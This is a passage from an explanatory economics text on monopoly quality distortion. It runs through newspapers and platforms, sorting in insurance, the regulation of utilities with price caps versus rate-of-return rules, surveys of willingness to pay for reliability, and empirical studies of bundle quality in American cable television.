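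Garrett, Gomes and Maestri make a similar point about firms that offer several versions of a product. If buyers' preferences were public, every buyer would get the efficient quality. A firm selling anything else could switch to the efficient version, adjust the price so the buyer was no worse off, and keep the gain.

Few sellers can do this. Tirole notes that the seller would have to know each person's demand, not just total demand, and prevent buyers from reselling to each other. If people buy several units, the seller must also vary the price with the quantity. A concert hall would have to know what every listener would pay and stop keen listeners from getting their tickets through less keen friends. Prices negotiated with each customer, as in some contracts for AI systems, come closer to this than a posted price does.

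### Sibly's reformulation

In Swan's theorem, customers care about hours of light, and bulbs are only a way of getting them. Sibly's 2003 paper applies this idea to quality in general. Spence and Sheshinski started from a demand curve for items and assumed that people would pay more for better ones. Sibly objects that this doesn't fully specify consumers' preferences, because it doesn't separate the different reasons someone might want a better item.

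People may value quality because a better item gives them more of whatever they consume it for. In Sibly's example, the experience of eating cheese is the number of tastes multiplied by the quality of each taste. Sibly therefore measures output as the number of items times the quality per item, as in Swan's theorem, where the quality of a light bulb is the number of hours it lasts. People may also value quality for its own sake, however much they consume, perhaps because they like knowing that the cheese is good. Sibly calls this an "autonomous taste" for quality, which may or may not lead them to buy more at a given price per unit of quality.

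Without such a taste, the monopolist and the planner both choose the quality that minimises the cost of their output. They choose the same quality if the cost-minimising one doesn't depend on how much they produce.

The monopolist sets quality too low when buyers' autonomous taste for it has no effect on demand. Sibly's example is again the water pressure that households value in case of fire. Suppose households use 4 units of water service, a measure that combines volume and pressure. A unit costs 2 to supply at ordinary pressure and 2.50 at high pressure, and the protection against fire is worth 3 to them in total. High pressure would add 3 in value and 2 in cost. But a utility that charges only for use would get no extra revenue from high pressure, so it supplies water at ordinary pressure.

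A planner would also supply more water service than the monopolist, which could change the best pressure. Sibly shows that the monopolist's quality remains below the full optimum as long as the cheapest quality does not fall when output grows. That condition holds when costs are proportional to the number of items, and in the standard case where the cost of quality is separate from the cost of quantity.

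That restricts the claim that quality can err in either direction, but only in some cases. If the taste for quality does make people buy more, the monopolist also raises quality above the cheapest level, and may raise it more or less than the planner would. Sibly accepts that the reformulation doesn't remove the ambiguity that Spence had called "somewhat discouraging", and argues only against too much pessimism. Sibly also suggests that preferences like those of the water customers are realistic for public utilities, but supports this with examples rather than data.

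The argument also doesn't rule out excess quality at the concert hall, because each listener there buys one ticket or none and would pay more for it if the booklets were better. Sibly criticizes models of this kind on separate grounds in *The Determinants of the Quantity-Quality Balance in Monopoly* (2007), using the example of a coffee shop whose customers can choose between more cups and better ones. Models with one unit per buyer leave out that choice, so they suit concert tickets and broadband connections better than coffee or water.

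Even where people do make that choice, a monopolist's quality could be too high or too low. *Examining Skewed Quality* divides the monopolist's decision into cutting output and changing the balance between quantity and quality for a given production cost. If the monopolist shifts the balance towards quantity, buyers would get more value from fewer, better items at the same total production cost. But its lower output may call for higher quality than the planner's larger output does, and Sibly finds that the monopolist's quality can then be above or below the planner's.

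## Newspapers, platforms and insurance: many kinds of marginal buyer

A newspaper can resemble either the broadband company or the concert hall, depending on whether people pay for it or have to be talked into taking it. In an exercise that Zhang solves, readers differ only in their education, e. From a paper with A pages of advertisements at price P, a reader gets

(α − βA)e − P.

The constant α is the value of the articles and β is the annoyance of a page of advertising. Education, e, multiplies both, so more educated readers get more from the articles and also mind the advertisements more. Quality here is freedom from advertising, and a reader values one page fewer at βe.

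If the price is positive, people buy only if the articles outweigh the annoyance, so α − βA is positive and the readers are the people with e above P/(α − βA). The marginal reader is the least educated reader and minds advertisements least. To keep its readership after adding a page of advertisements, the publisher only has to compensate that reader, so it prints too many advertisements given its readership.

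Now suppose the publisher pushes the paper on people so aggressively that the price is in effect negative, and some still refuse it. Then α − βA must be negative, and the most educated people are the hardest to persuade. The marginal reader is therefore the most educated reader and the one most averse to advertisements, so the paper carries too few of them.

Zhang gives no numbers, so this example assumes that e is spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is 1, and A pages of advertisements bring in 1.5A − A²/4 per reader. This revenue equals the full value of the advertisements to the advertisers. One more page then brings in about 1.5 − A/2 per reader. The two newspapers differ in their articles and printing costs.

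| | Paper with a positive price | Paper with a negative price |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the articles, α | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a copy | 2 | 0.5 |
| Most profitable price | 2 | −0.75 |
| Readers | more educated half | less educated half |
| Marginal reader's e | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average reader's e | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pages of advertising | 2 | 2 |
| Best number of pages for the same readers | 1.5 | 2.5 |

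Both publishers stop at 2 pages, where another page would bring in 0.5 per reader and annoy the marginal reader by 0.5. The marginal reader is the same person in both markets, but the other readers are more educated than that person in the first market and less educated in the second. As a result, the first paper has too much advertising and the second too little.

### A mixed group at the margin

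In that exercise, only one kind of reader is ever marginal. In practice, a reader who loves the articles and hates the advertisements may be as close to cancelling as one who is lukewarm about both.

Suppose a newspaper would lose 40 readers if it raised its price by 1 penny. Thirty of them are tolerant of advertising and would each pay 1 penny to avoid another page of it. The other ten are averse and would each pay 5 pence. An extra page is then like a price rise of 1 penny for tolerant readers and 5 pence for averse ones, so at an unchanged price it would drive away 30 tolerant readers and 50 averse ones. A price cut of 2 pence would bring in 80 readers, 40 for each penny, and restore the total. This 2 pence is the average amount the 40 marginal readers would pay to avoid the page.

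The same reasoning works for any product. Let u(s,θ) be the willingness to pay of a buyer of type θ, where θ can now stand for several characteristics at once, and let N(P,s) be the number of people who buy. To keep N constant as quality rises, the price has to change at the rate

dP/ds = −(∂N/∂s)/(∂N/∂P) = E[u_s | marginal buyers].

The numerator adds up the marginal buyers' valuations of quality and the denominator counts those buyers, so the ratio is their average valuation. This average replaces the single marginal buyer's valuation, both in the seller's condition and in the comparison with the average among all buyers.

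### When the other users are the quality

A credit card is more useful if more shops accept it. For cardholders, the number of merchants is therefore part of the card's quality, and the card company chooses that quality by deciding how many merchants to attract. In Weyl's account of platforms, a cardholder whose card is good at s merchants gains

B + bs − P,

where B is what the card is worth regardless of the merchants and b is what each merchant adds. Cardholders can differ in both B and b, so the marginal ones are a mixed group.

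Suppose there are 1,000 cardholders, and one more merchant is worth 3 to the average cardholder but only 1 on average to marginal cardholders. The merchant is worth 3,000 to cardholders in total, but the company can raise the card fee by only 1 without losing customers, so it gains 1,000. A planner would charge the merchant the cost of serving it minus 3,000. The company subtracts only 1,000 and then adds the usual monopoly mark-up.

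Weyl suggests that American Express is in this position, because its most loyal cardholders are those who most value being able to use the card. It would then charge merchants too much and do too little to attract them. At the *New York Times*, by contrast, loyal readers have high incomes and dislike advertising more than marginal readers do, so the paper may sell advertising too cheaply and carry too much of it. Its market power over advertisers could therefore be beneficial, because it raises the price of advertising.

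If cardholders differed only in B, they would all place the same value on an additional merchant, as the camera buyers did on postage, and there would be no Spence distortion. If they differed only in b, they would be like the broadband customers, and the platform would attract too few merchants.

Weyl's account also yields testable predictions. If attracting cardholders becomes more expensive, American Express will keep only those who care more about merchants, and it will lower merchant fees to attract more merchants. If delivery costs rise and the *Times* loses its least committed subscribers, it will carry fewer advertisements. Weyl offers both predictions as illustrations, without data, and mentions work in which the economist Ulrich Kaiser argues that readers don't dislike advertising.

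An ordinary seller can reduce the distortion by offering several versions of its product. Weyl expects platforms to do this less, because once a merchant accepts a payment card, letting every cardholder use it there costs nothing extra, so excluding some would be wasteful. The distortion may therefore matter more for platforms than for the products Spence had in mind.

Tan and Wright (2021), in *Pricing Distortions in Multi-Sided Platforms*, identify two reasons besides the Spence distortion why a platform's prices differ from a planner's. They call these the displacement and scale distortions. Under some conditions the displacement distortion exactly offsets the Spence distortion. In one of their examples, the monopolist charges users on both sides less than the planner would.

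### Which buyers an improvement attracts

When the newspaper adds a page of advertising and cuts its price by 2 pence, it gains 30 tolerant readers, who would pay only 1 penny to avoid the extra page, and loses 30 averse readers. The total number of readers stays the same. If the averse readers are richer, and advertisers pay 4 pence more to reach each of them than to reach a tolerant reader, this change in readership costs the newspaper 120 pence in advertising revenue.

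Veiga and Weyl (2016), in *Product Design in Selection Markets*, call this effect sorting. Let c(s,θ) be the cost of serving a buyer of type θ, minus anything the seller earns from others by having that buyer, such as advertising revenue. Let M be the number of buyers the seller would lose if it raised the price by one unit. For a given number of buyers q, the most profitable quality satisfies

q·E[u_s | marginal buyers] = q·E[c_s | all buyers] + M·Cov(u_s, c | marginal buyers).

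Only the last term is new. The covariance is positive if the marginal buyers who most want the improvement are also the most expensive to serve. The improvement then replaces buyers who cost less to serve with buyers who cost more, which gives the seller a reason to keep quality lower.

For the newspaper, M is 40 and the covariance between distaste for advertising and advertising revenue is 3, so their product is the 120 pence. Because revenue counts as a negative cost, the sorting term for one fewer page of advertising is −120, which gives the newspaper another reason to carry less advertising.

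Under monopoly, sorting adds no further distortion. Veiga and Weyl (2012) point out in *Multidimensional Product Design* that a monopolist and a planner facing the same marginal buyers have the same incentive to sort. Replacing one customer with another who costs less to serve saves real resources, and nobody loses much, since marginal buyers hardly care whether they buy.

The sorting term disappears if there is only one kind of marginal buyer, as in the earlier models. It can also disappear when marginal buyers differ. In another of Zhang's exercises, willingness to pay is proportional to quality, so everyone who is just willing to pay P for quality s values quality equally, at P/s per unit. An increase in quality then appeals no more to the costly marginal buyers than to the others.

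Sellers use many kinds of features to sort their customers. Lenders ask for down payments partly to deter borrowers who are unlikely to repay. Veiga and Weyl (2011), in *Multidimensional Heterogeneity and Platform Design*, give the example of American radio stations in the 1920s, which introduced soap operas to attract the women who controlled household spending, because advertisers most wanted to reach them. A newspaper could in principle use its political slant in the same way. But Veiga and Weyl interpret results by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro as showing almost no covariance between readers' wealth and their taste for slant, so a newspaper would gain little from using slant this way.

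On a platform, sorting can reinforce itself, because the users an improvement attracts may change the quality again. In the 2011 paper's example of a phone network, people differ in how many calls they make and how much they value a busy network. Suppose each unit of extra activity attracts a mix of users who add another half unit. An initial increase of one unit then grows to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 units. Veiga, Weyl and White (2017), in *Multidimensional Platform Design*, use this kind of feedback to interpret Facebook's early growth, when it admitted students at Harvard first, then at other elite universities, and later everyone else.

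### Insurance

The cost of insuring someone depends on who they are, so sorting matters especially here. In a 2013 draft of their article, Veiga and Weyl (2013), in *Product Design in Selection Markets*, model an insurer that pays a share s of each customer's losses. A customer has an expected loss μ and a number v that measures how much they dislike their risk, equal to their risk aversion times the variance of the loss. Their willingness to pay is

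sμ + ½[1 − (1 − s)²]v,

and the insurer's expected cost of serving them is sμ. The first part of willingness to pay is the expected value of the insurer's payments, and the second is the value of greater certainty.

Suppose the insurer covers half of all losses for a premium of 600. One marginal customer has an expected loss of 900 and v = 400. Another has an expected loss of 600 and v = 800. Both would pay exactly 600, but the first is expected to cost the insurer 450 and the second 300. One more percentage point of coverage is worth about 11 to the first and 10 to the second.

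Suppose the insurer would lose ten customers of each kind if it raised its premium by 1. It can then add the extra point of coverage, charge 10.50 more and keep the same number of customers. But it gains five high-cost customers and loses five low-cost ones, which adds about 750 to its costs on top of the larger payments to everyone else.

The cautious customer values the extra point less because half coverage has already removed three-quarters of the variance in their losses. Each further point reduces the risk by less than the one before, but raises the expected payment by the same amount. Marginal customers value extra coverage at P/s − sv/2. This value is lowest for the most cautious of them, who also have the smallest expected losses, so a larger share always attracts the more expensive marginal customers.

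Sorting is a change in who buys when the number of buyers stays the same. It differs from adverse selection in the usual sense, where the people keenest to buy insurance cost the most to cover, so average cost falls as more people buy. Even if cautious people tend to be healthy, so that the keenest buyers cost little to cover, raising the share of costs a policy covers still attracts the more expensive of the marginal customers.

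Veiga and Weyl find in simulations that a smaller deductible or a higher cap on payments also attracts customers who are expensive to insure, but that covering a wider range of conditions in full attracts cautious customers who cost less to insure. They suggest this may help explain why insurers make customers share costs but rarely make coverage of a loss depend on chance.

Competition gives sorting more weight. Dividing the seller's condition by q turns the sorting term into the covariance divided by q/M. When the seller has also chosen the most profitable price, q/M is its mark-up over the cost of a marginal buyer, so a smaller mark-up makes the covariance matter more. In Veiga and Weyl's model of two rival insurers, everyone buys from one or the other, and full coverage would be best because insurance doesn't make anyone more careless. Neither insurer offers it, since each gains by driving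 costly customers to its rival. Coverage rises towards full as the insurers gain market power. The model leaves out the Spence distortion by assuming that marginal customers are typical of all customers, so it doesn't show that a real insurance monopoly would choose the right coverage.

The drug lists of American health plans provide evidence of sorting. On the insurance exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act, insurers can't turn patients away or charge them more for being ill. In *Screening in Contract Design*, Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2019) found that the exchanges' compensation payments make most kinds of patient worth insuring, but a minority, identifiable by the drugs they need, remain predictably unprofitable. Insurers had designed their coverage of those drugs in a way that would discourage these patients from enrolling.

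In an earlier version of the study, Geruso and colleagues compared these drug lists with those of employers' plans, which have no such reason to discourage patients. They again found a distortion consistent with sorting. The comparison helps rule out the possibility that all insurers cover these drugs badly. But insurers on the exchanges often compete, so the finding is evidence of sorting and not of a monopolist neglecting its average customer.

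## Regulated utilities and the missing average

A household with poor water pressure can't switch to another water network, whereas Americans who dislike their health plan's drug list can often change insurers. Economists call such a network a natural monopoly because one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (Joskow 2007) lists important parts of the water, electricity, gas and telephone industries as examples. Governments usually accept the single supplier and regulate its price.

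One way to regulate a utility is to cap its price. Cowan, in *Price-cap regulation*, explains that the capped price doesn't fall when the company cuts its costs, so the company has a full incentive to cut them. But lowering quality is one way to cut costs.

If the cap fixes the price at p̄, and D(p,s) is again the number of buyers, the company raises quality until

(p̄ − C_q)·D_s = C_s.

The left-hand side is the profit on the extra customers that better quality attracts. The company earns no more from its existing customers, because it can't raise the price.

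An improvement worth 1 to the marginal customers attracts as many new customers as a price cut of 1 would. An unregulated monopolist sets its price so that it would gain equally from attracting those customers and from charging everybody 1 more. A binding price cap rules out the price rise and also lowers the price, which reduces the profit on each new customer. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to improve quality. That incentive almost disappears if hardly anyone would connect or disconnect because of quality, as with water.

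At the quality the company chooses, a small improvement at the capped price would barely change its profit, and every customer would gain the full value they place on it. So a little more quality would always raise total surplus. This applies even to the concert hall, whose booklets were too good when it could set its own price.

In Tirole's exercise with evenly spread types, the monopolist and the planner choose the same quality, but the monopolist charges twice as much. If a regulator capped the price at the planner's level, the monopolist would cut quality from 0.67 to 0.41, so the cap would not achieve the full optimum.

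| | Quality | Share served | Price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Best cap without a quality standard | 0.579 | 0.370 | 0.365 | 0.113 |
| Cap at the planner's price | 0.408 | 0.455 | 0.222 | 0.106 |
| The same cap with a quality standard | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.148 |

The strict cap connects more people but leaves total surplus lower than with no regulation. Even the best cap achieves little without a quality standard. A quality standard also failed on its own, but the two together reach the full optimum, provided the regulator knows which quality to require.

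The evidence from American telephone companies is less clear than the theory. In a review of the research, Abel (2000) associates price caps with lower prices, higher productivity and more modern networks, but calls the results for service quality mixed. Modernising a network to save money may also improve the service, which could offset some of the incentive to cut quality.

The theory also changes if the company sells several versions. A monopolist often makes its basic version worse so that keen customers will pay for the better one. Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987), in *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, found that a price ceiling leads the monopolist to improve the low end of its range, and that a sufficiently slight ceiling raises welfare. When the price of the best version is capped, the company gains less from worsening the basic one.

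### Two towns with the same sales records

The regulator needs the average valuation to set a quality standard, and Spence saw finding it as the central difficulty. Suppose a water company serves two towns, one on a hill and one in a valley, with 1,000 connected households in each. The regulated price is 300 a year, and each connection costs 100 a year to run.

In each town, 100 of the connected households have their own wells, as do some households that haven't connected. Only the households with wells are close to the margin. For every price rise of 10, five of them would disconnect, and for every price cut of 10, five more would connect. The other 900 connected households in each town would pay at least 600.

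New pumps would improve the pressure at a cost of 30,000 a year per town, or 30 per household. In both towns, the households with wells would pay 20 more for better pressure. The others would pay 60 more on the hill, where the pressure is poor, but only 10 more in the valley. The pumps are therefore worth 56,000 a year to the hill town's customers, an average of 56 per household, and 11,000 to the valley's, an average of 11. Only the hill town should get pumps, because the valley's average is below the cost of 30 per household.

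But the two towns' sales records look the same. If the regulator tried the pumps in both, it would find that raising the price by 20 kept connections at 1,000 in each. To tell the towns apart, it would have to raise the price above 600, until households without wells began to disconnect. It could instead fit a demand curve to the sales and extend it to higher prices, but the answer would then depend on the shape it assumed for the curve.

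Selling good pressure as an optional extra would reveal more, but a shared network often makes that impossible. Moszoro (2016) notes in *Coasean Quality of Regulated Goods* that the richest rail passenger suffers from defective tracks just as the poorest does.

Under a price cap, the company would not install the pumps in either town. Better pressure at an unchanged price would attract ten new households, who would bring in only 2,000 a year after running costs.

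### Regulating the return on capital

In the same paper, Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation "may have attractive features" when the company can vary quality. Under this system, the regulator limits the company's profit to a percentage of the capital it has invested, and prices follow costs closely.

Suppose the pumps need 300,000 of capital in each town. Investors require a return of 8 per cent, or 24,000 a year, and upkeep costs 6,000, which together make the 30,000. If the regulator allows a return of 10 per cent, the company can collect 36,000 a year for the pumps, 6,000 more than they cost. To do so, it raises the price by about 38 and loses about nine of the households with wells. Hardly anyone else would consider leaving, so the company can collect the money, and it installs the pumps.

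A company with capital K, an allowed return f and a cost of capital r can earn at most (f − r)K above its costs. If it is already at that limit, it can earn more only by investing more. The resulting tendency to invest too much is called the Averch–Johnson effect. It is usually a criticism of rate-of-return regulation, because the company may build capacity that nobody needs. But if better quality takes more capital, the same tendency raises quality, and so works against the neglect of inframarginal customers. The regulator doesn't need to know the average valuation for this to happen.

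But the company would also install the pumps in the valley, where they cost nearly three times what they are worth, because its incentive to install them depends on the gap between f and r, not on what customers want. Rate-of-return regulation therefore suits the hill town, while the valley would be better served by a price cap.

The argument also fails if the allowed return is no higher than the cost of capital. The tendency to over-invest arises only when the return is higher, according to *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)*, an entry in the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online reference work for regulators.

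The argument also fails for quality that depends mainly on labour, such as quick repairs or a well-staffed helpline. Hiring another repair crew adds to costs but not to the capital on which the company earns its return. Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1988), in *The Multiproduct Firm, Quality Choice, and Regulation*, studied a monopolist selling to two groups of customers who differ in their willingness to pay for quality. They found that rate-of-return regulation raises quality for both groups if the high-quality goods are capital-intensive, and lowers it for both if the low-quality goods are.

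The company may also add capital that doesn't improve quality. In a study of electricity and gas utilities, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that raising the allowed return on equity by one percentage point increased new capital investment by about 5 per cent. They estimate that consumers may be paying $2–20 billion a year more than they would if allowed returns had fallen in line with capital markets. This is good evidence that utilities respond to the incentive, but it doesn't show that customers got better service.

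*Rate of return regulation and product variety* (Besanko and Donnenfeld, 1988) gives a more favourable result. Its monopolist offers several versions of a product because customers differ and it can't tell them apart. Besanko and Donnenfeld found that, under plausible assumptions about technology, regulating the rate of return raises the quality offered to every customer and widens the range of products. Consumers as a group always gain, although some get a higher quality than is socially best.

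Total welfare also rises if the allowed return is close to what the monopolist would earn without regulation. In the standard model of this kind, an unregulated seller provides the efficient quality to its keenest customers and too little to the others. Raising quality slightly for everyone therefore loses almost no welfare on the keenest customers and gains more on the rest. A tighter limit on the return could push quality much too high for the keenest customers, so the welfare gain isn't guaranteed under every limit.

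Moszoro argues that rate-of-return regulation is more efficient than a price cap when all users share the same quality. Suppose a regulator caps the price and sets the minimum quality too low. Customers might be willing to pay more for better service, but the cap prevents the company from charging for it. If the regulator fixed the company's profit instead, price and quality could rise together. However, Moszoro's model has a single representative consumer, so the marginal and average valuations of quality can't differ. The model shows how a cap can block a worthwhile improvement, but not how a regulator could distinguish the two valuations when they do differ.

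### Asking households what they would pay

The most direct way to find the average is to survey a sample of all customers, including those who would never disconnect. For the Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024), 3,600 households answered a survey in September and October 2024 that asked them to consider two unexpected power cuts a year, each lasting an hour at an off-peak time on a winter weekday.

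Survey respondents first said whether their household would pay a certain amount, between A$2 and A$11 a month, to avoid both power cuts. The amount was then doubled for those who said yes and halved for those who said no. Finally, respondents gave the most they would pay. The regulator capped these answers at A$32 a month, roughly the cost of a backup power system.

Households would pay an average of A$4.92 a month, or about A$59 a year, to avoid the two power cuts. Suppose a household would have used one kilowatt-hour during the cuts and paid 30 cents for it. If the electricity company could not raise its price, preventing the cuts would bring it 30 cents in sales from that household, though the household would pay A$59 to avoid them.

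To value other kinds of power cut, the regulator had each household choose eight times among three possible power cuts, some of which came with a discount on the bill. The length of the power cut mattered most. In suburban New South Wales, the estimates imply that households would pay A$10.59 a month more to avoid three-hour power cuts than one-hour ones. The regulator then divided the values by the electricity households would have used, and weighted them by how often each kind of power cut happens. The result for households across the national market was A$41.48 per kilowatt-hour. Network companies use such figures to decide whether an investment in reliability is worth its cost.

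Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) describes a similar exercise in Texas. It estimated how much households would pay to avoid power cuts and how much the cuts cost businesses, and weighted the results to match the population.

The Australian average of A$4.92 hides large differences between households. About 37 per cent would pay nothing, while the 3.1 per cent at the A$32 limit account for about A$1 of the average, so a higher limit could have raised it noticeably. Owners of electric cars would pay A$10.27 on average and other households A$4.81. Households with solar panels would pay less than those without. The regulator suggests this may be because some wrongly expect their panels to work during a power cut.

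The figures can also change sharply between surveys. For industrial businesses other than the very largest, the value per kilowatt-hour fell from A$76.89 in 2019, adjusted for inflation, to A$33.49 in 2024. The Australian Energy Regulator attributes the fall in business values mainly to lower willingness to pay, but says changes in which businesses took part may have contributed.

The main objection is that people may not have a settled valuation to report. The Australian advocacy group PIAC argued in its *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024) that the public was being asked, in a very short survey, about trade-offs too complex even for energy professionals. Later that year, renamed the Justice and Equity Centre (JEC), it repeated in its *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability methodology final determination* (2024) that surveys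 should be combined with methods that let people deliberate, because otherwise estimates of willingness to pay were likely to be substantially wrong.

The experience of Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, supports the objection. Ofwat sets performance targets, rewards companies that beat them and penalises companies that miss them. If the reward for an improvement equals what it is worth to all customers together, a company will make every improvement that is worth more than it costs, even under a price cap. With such rewards, the water company in the example would get 56,000 a year for pumps on the hill and 11,000 for pumps in the valley, and would install only the pumps on the hill.

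For the 2019 price review, companies ran their own surveys, and the resulting valuations differed in ways that customers' circumstances couldn't explain. Ofwat's *PR24* (2023) cites a study by Metcalfe and Sen that traced much of the variation to how the companies asked their questions. Ofwat therefore commissioned one survey for all companies, with 12,567 household interviews. People compared the impact of 26 kinds of incident, then said whether they would accept two of them in return for various amounts of compensation. The median household would have wanted about £56 for a planned six-hour interruption to its water supply, and £177 for having to boil its water for 48 hours.

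Most of the rankings made sense. Longer incidents bothered people more than shorter ones of the same kind, and people who used hosepipes minded a hosepipe ban more than others did. But turning the answers into rewards was much harder. To value a reduction in leaks, for example, Ofwat needed to know how much that reduction would lower the chance of a drought restriction. It couldn't complete this step for half of its performance measures. Most of the rewards it could calculate were outside the expected range, some implausibly low and others implausibly high.

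Ofwat stopped using the valuations directly. It based the rewards on the share of investors' returns it wanted to put at risk, and gave more weight to the outcomes that customers ranked highly. The rewards still reflect customers' priorities but no longer measure what an improvement is worth, so they can't ensure that companies make only the improvements worth their cost.

A survey doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In the two towns, the regulator would make the wrong decision about the hill only if it estimated the average at below 30, little more than half the true figure of 56. It would be wrong about the valley only if its estimate was nearly three times too high. If the true average were 33 or 27, however, an error of a little over a tenth could reverse the decision, and wording the question differently might be enough to cause an error that large.

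## Cable television: measuring the distortion

Economists can try to infer what quality is worth to people from what they buy, instead of asking them. This is difficult because, as the two water towns show, sales reveal little about households that would never disconnect. Economists therefore assume a general shape for households' tastes and fit it to the sales data. Two studies of American cable television used this approach to measure how far quality was from the optimum, and reached opposite conclusions.

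Cable television was well suited to measuring the distortion because most towns had a single cable company, which gave economists thousands of local monopolies to compare. Each company decided which channels to put in a bundle and what to charge. If a company sold several bundles, the larger ones contained every channel in the smaller ones, so economists could represent quality with a single number, s.

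### Working backwards from prices

The calculation starts by estimating households' tastes. Comparing how much subscriptions fall where the price is higher with how much they rise where the bundle has more channels shows what extra channels are worth to households near the margin. A formula for how tastes vary, such as a bell curve, then gives the valuations of everyone else.

Economists rarely see a company's costs, but they can infer them by assuming that the company maximises profit. Suppose 1,000 households pay $30 a month, and 100 of them would leave if the price rose by $1. With that rise, the company would gain about $1,000 and lose its profit on 100 households. If $30 is the most profitable price, that profit must be about $10 a household, so each household costs about $20 to serve. Similarly, if the marginal households would pay $2 for a small improvement in the bundle, the improvement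 must cost about $2 per household, or the company would have chosen a different quality.

Economists use tastes and costs to calculate the prices and bundles that would maximise total surplus. The distortion is the difference between these and the actual prices and bundles.

### Small bundles with too few channels

Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, applied this method to data from 1995 on 1,042 cable systems, when satellite companies had only 3.4 per cent of the market. Of these, 730 systems sold one bundle, 240 sold two and 72 sold three.

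They used a model that the economists Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen published in 1978. As in the broadband example, a household of type θ gains θs − p from a bundle of quality s and price p. The bundle costs s²/2 per household to supply, so the efficient quality for that household is θ.

A company with two bundles has a reason to leave channels out of the smaller one. If the small bundle is too good, keen households will switch to it unless the company charges less for the large one. Let n₁ and n₂ be the shares of households that buy the small and large bundles, and θ₁ and θ₂ the lowest types that buy each. The most profitable qualities are

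s₁ = θ₁ − (n₂/n₁)(θ₂ − θ₁) and s₂ = θ₂.

The shortfall in the small bundle is greater when more households buy the large one, because the company then has more revenue to protect.

In Kamas, Utah, 35 per cent of households bought a small bundle for $15.79 and 31 per cent bought a large one for $22.70. The only pair of types that fits these figures is θ₁ = 4.31 and θ₂ = 5.04. The small bundle's quality is then 3.67, which is 15 per cent below the efficient level of 4.31. Prices were similar in Odessa, Texas, but 60 per cent of households bought the large bundle and only 6 per cent bought the small one, whose quality was 25 per cent below the efficient level.

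Across all systems with two bundles, the smaller bundle's quality was on average 45 per cent below the efficient level. In systems with three, the smallest bundle was 30 per cent below and the middle one 11 per cent below. These are percentages of the efficient quality, although the abstract describes them as percentages of the offered quality. The 45 per cent shortfall was worth slightly less than seven popular channels combined, including CNN and the Discovery Channel.

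These figures are lower bounds because they compare each bundle with what its marginal buyer would want, and the other buyers have higher types and would want more. In the 730 systems with only one bundle, the measured shortfall is zero because, in the model, a company with one bundle gives its marginal buyer the efficient quality. The measure therefore misses the Spence distortion in these systems, which arises because the company chooses quality to suit that buyer.

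Crawford and Shum also made a rough estimate for the average buyer, assuming that types are spread evenly among the buyers of each bundle. Under this assumption, quality in systems with one bundle was between 10 and 38 per cent too low. This is the closest they come to measuring the Spence distortion itself. The range is wide because the data contain little information about how keen the keenest subscribers are.

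Crawford and Shum's estimates are less sensitive to costs than they suggest. They warn that the estimates depend heavily on how fast costs rise with quality, and their shortfalls grow to between 69 and 79 per cent if a bundle costs s³/3 instead of s²/2. But they calculate these shortfalls by subtracting s from θ, and θ is the efficient quality only when the cost is s²/2. When the cost is s³/3, the efficient quality is √θ. Relative to √θ, their average figures give shortfalls of about 11, 30 and 44 per cent, almost the same as before.

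A more serious limitation is that Crawford and Shum assumed the Mussa–Rosen model instead of testing it. In that model, a monopolist never supplies too much quality, so they could use the data to estimate the size of the shortfall but not to test whether there was one.

### Local oversight

In about 12 per cent of the markets, the local authority had registered with the federal regulator to control the price of basic cable. Crawford and Shum found that the smaller bundles in these markets were about 24 per cent better than in other markets. They cost $3.55 more but offered about 17 per cent more quality per dollar. The largest bundles were only 3 per cent better, and companies in these markets sold more bundles on average.

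This pattern resembles what Besanko and colleagues predicted for a minimum quality standard. Federal law required the basic bundle to include local broadcast channels, and by 1995 the price controls had little force. But registration may also have been a sign that residents were already pressing the company for better service.

Authorities may also have been more likely to register where service was poor, which would make oversight look less effective than it was. To correct for this, Crawford and Shum used the rural share of the population to predict which authorities would register. The estimated benefit grew but became so imprecise that they could no longer rule out that oversight had no effect.

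The longer history of cable regulation is less encouraging. *Cable Regulation in the Internet Era* (Crawford 2014) surveys the evidence and finds that periods of price regulation brought slightly lower prices and possibly lower quality. When the federal regulator capped the price per channel in 1993, many cable companies moved popular channels into new, unregulated bundles.

### Large bundles with too many channels

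Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019), in *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, examined the years 1997 to 2006, when satellite television was growing quickly. They estimated that prices were 33 to 74 per cent above the social optimum and that qualities were 23 to 55 per cent above it.

Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2018) explain the method in a full draft with the same title. The data cover 3,931 cable systems. They measured quality by counting the channels in each bundle, giving more weight to those that cost cable companies more, such as the sports channel ESPN. Households could choose cable, satellite or neither, and they differed in how much they cared about quality, how much they minded paying, and how much they liked each provider for other reasons.

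Cable companies improve their bundles partly because households value the improvement and partly for reasons that also affect demand directly. To separate the two, Crawford and colleagues used the prices and qualities that each cable system's owner chose in other towns. These reflect the owner's costs, such as the fees it negotiates with channels, but should be unrelated to local demand.

The table compares the average bundles with those a planner would offer if it had to sell the same number of bundles. Prices are per month, in 1997 dollars.

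| | Actual price | Planner's price | Actual quality | Planner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bundle | $22.34 | $17.14 | 3.26 | 3.44 |
| Two bundles: small | $18.08 | $10.91 | 3.07 | 1.57 |
| Two bundles: large | $33.30 | $14.40 | 5.25 | 3.54 |
| Three bundles: small | $18.19 | $10.08 | 2.55 | 0.90 |
| Three bundles: medium | $33.85 | $12.99 | 7.36 | 2.74 |
| Three bundles: large | $61.00 | $15.29 | 9.13 | 3.88 |

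The percentages in the abstract are the cuts a planner would make from the actual levels, so the excess as a percentage of the optimum is larger. For example, if a planner would cut quality by 55 per cent, the actual quality is more than twice the optimum.

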